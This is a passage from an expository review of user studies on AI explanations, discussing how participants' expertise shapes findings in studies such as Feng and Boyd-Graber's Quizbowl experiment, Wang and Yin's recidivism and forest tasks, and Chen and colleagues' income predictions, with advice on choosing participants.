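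Randomly assigning people within each level of expertise keeps the arms of a study balanced in expertise. Suppose a study has 20 loan officers and 20 students, and the officers score 90% on the test and the students 60%, whether or not they see an explanation. If the researchers divide all 40 at random into two arms of 20, there is about a one in nine chance that one arm will get at least 13 of the officers. With 13 officers in one arm and seven in the other, the arms' average scores would differ by 9 points even though the explanation had no effect. The researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning half the officers to each arm and doing the same with the students.

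This gives a fairer estimate of the explanation's average effect, but it doesn't stop officers from using what they know. Testing whether the explanation helps officers more than students also takes a much larger study, because detecting a difference between the two groups' gains takes about four times as many people as detecting an average gain of the same size.

### Do experts and novices respond differently?

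Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, compared experts and novices at Quizbowl, a trivia game in which the question appears word by word and players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong interruption loses five. Players had an AI teammate, and the researchers randomly switched three displays on and off: a list of its guesses with scores, highlighting of the words important to its guesses, and passages from its training data that supported its best guess.

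Feng and Boyd-Graber analyzed answers from 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts (experts), who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 Mechanical Turk workers (novices), who answered 600. Highlighting helped the experts' accuracy most, while the supporting passages helped the novices most. Without the AI's help, novices interrupted questions much later than experts. With it, they interrupted at about the same point but were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that the novices trusted the AI too much.

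But the groups differed in more than expertise. The enthusiasts competed against each other for prizes, whereas each novice played alone. Novices may also have gained simply from being given an answer they did not know, because the supporting passages appeared under the AI's best guess.

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, varied the subject of the task instead of the kind of participant. In one experiment, 782 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and in another, 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about one of these subjects, presumably reoffending. Participants judged 32 cases, first alone and then with the AI's prediction, which came with either no explanation or one of four types.

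The researchers checked whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. According to the extended journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, many explanations achieved none of these goals on the unfamiliar subject. On the more familiar subject, scores showing how much each feature contributed to a prediction achieved more of them. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to use an explanation, but forests and defendants differ in many other ways, and two subjects are too few to separate the effect of familiarity from those other differences.

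Chen, Feng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of participants' knowledge by hiding the feature names in their income experiment. A separate group of 106 people saw the same profiles, but with "feature A" and "feature B" in place of age and education. They agreed with 70.6% of the AI's predictions, compared with 54.3% among people who saw the real labels (p < 0.001). People who can't judge an answer for themselves apparently tend to accept it. The gap was this large partly because half of the predictions contradicted common sense. If fewer had, people who saw the labels would have agreed more often, and the gap might have shrunk or even reversed.

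Knowledge of AI can change what people think of an explanation without helping them understand it. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed participants videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and lava. The robots moved identically, but one gave reasons for its moves in plain language, another only announced each move, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers from its decision algorithm. The participants were 96 students on a university AI course and 83 online workers screened to confirm they had no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups were similar in age and education.

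Both the students and the online workers tended to rank the robot that gave reasons highest. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements (p = 0.002), yet they ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one with the announcements (p = 0.011). The online workers showed no clear preference on intelligence. Since nobody had told the participants what the numbers meant, the students seem to have responded more to the presence of numbers than to their content. They had recently taken exams on the kind of algorithm that produced the numbers, though, so some may have recognised them. A developer who tests explanations on AI students could easily overestimate how much raw numbers will impress the public. The study collected rankings and written reasons for them but did not test performance, so it can't show whether either group would have used the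 explanations better.

If expertise changes results this much, readers need to know who took part. Ziadeh and Knoche, who reviewed 37 studies of AI support for data analysis, recommend that every study report its participants' knowledge of the subject, of AI and of data analysis. They blame the field's contradictory findings mainly on poorly described tasks, studies without a realistic context and too little testing with the intended users. Reporting expertise would help readers sort the findings, but it probably wouldn't resolve all the contradictions. Ziadeh and Knoche mention two studies in which specialists decided whether to accept an AI's recommended answer. One found that the specialists deferred to the AI too readily, and the other did not.

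### When a study needs people who know the subject

Rong and colleagues advise researchers to choose participants who don't know too much. That suits a simulation test, where knowing the right answers interferes with predicting the model's output. In a decision task, however, participants may need that knowledge for an explanation to be useful.

Chen, Feng and colleagues make their case by imagining an alien who has to sort news articles by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of letters with sport. It can't learn whether the model is right to do so, because the explanation comes from the model and contains no independent information about the world. The alien can therefore do no better than accept the model's answer. A person who knows what basketball is can notice when the word appears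 in an article about a company's finances, and overrule the model.

The researchers prove a formal version of this argument, assuming that the model's output is already the best answer that the information in the model allows and that participants bring no relevant knowledge. Few people know that little, but the argument gives a good reason to expect little from explanations when participants know almost nothing about the subject, as with the forests in Wang and Yin's study. A disappointing result in such a study is weak evidence of how specialists would fare.

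The study by Chen, Liao and colleagues shows how people use such knowledge. Twenty-six participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, judged either people's incomes or their professions from short profiles. They first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again while thinking aloud, with the AI's prediction and an explanation. For half of the cases the explanation came from LIME, and for the other half it was two similar past cases with the AI's predictions and the true answers.

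| | Alone | With LIME | With similar cases | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

People overruled the AI when they had a strong opinion of their own, when its reasons seemed wrong, or when they saw signs that it was unreliable. One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that some drivers earn good money. People with weaker opinions tended to defer to the AI. Even people whose first answer was correct sometimes abandoned it when the AI disagreed. They did so in 18 of 31 cases with LIME explanations, and in 14 of 38 with explanations that showed similar cases.

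These numbers are small, and Chen, Liao and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Similar cases also had an unfair advantage, because they came with true answers, which taught people something about the subject. In this study, whenever the AI had misjudged both similar cases, it was also wrong about the case in question, which gave people an unusually clear warning. No group saw the predictions without explanations.

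Researchers should therefore choose participants to suit the claim they are testing. To test whether an explanation teaches people how a model behaves, they can use lay people and an unfamiliar or invented subject. To test whether it helps people catch a model's mistakes, they need participants who could recognise a mistake. If the intended users are specialists, a study with novices may understate the benefit, because novices can't judge the reasons, or overstate it, because they have more to learn. Bank staff would be the wrong participants for a study of letters to rejected loan applicants, even if they are easy to recruit.

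When specialists are scarce, researchers can train lay people in a simple subject and test them on it, as Sixt and colleagues did by teaching participants about their animals. The participants then know enough to disagree with the model, and the researchers know exactly what each participant has learned. This training doesn't reproduce years of experience, so a tool for radiologists would still need a trial with radiologists, but a study with trained lay people can rule out weak explanations first.
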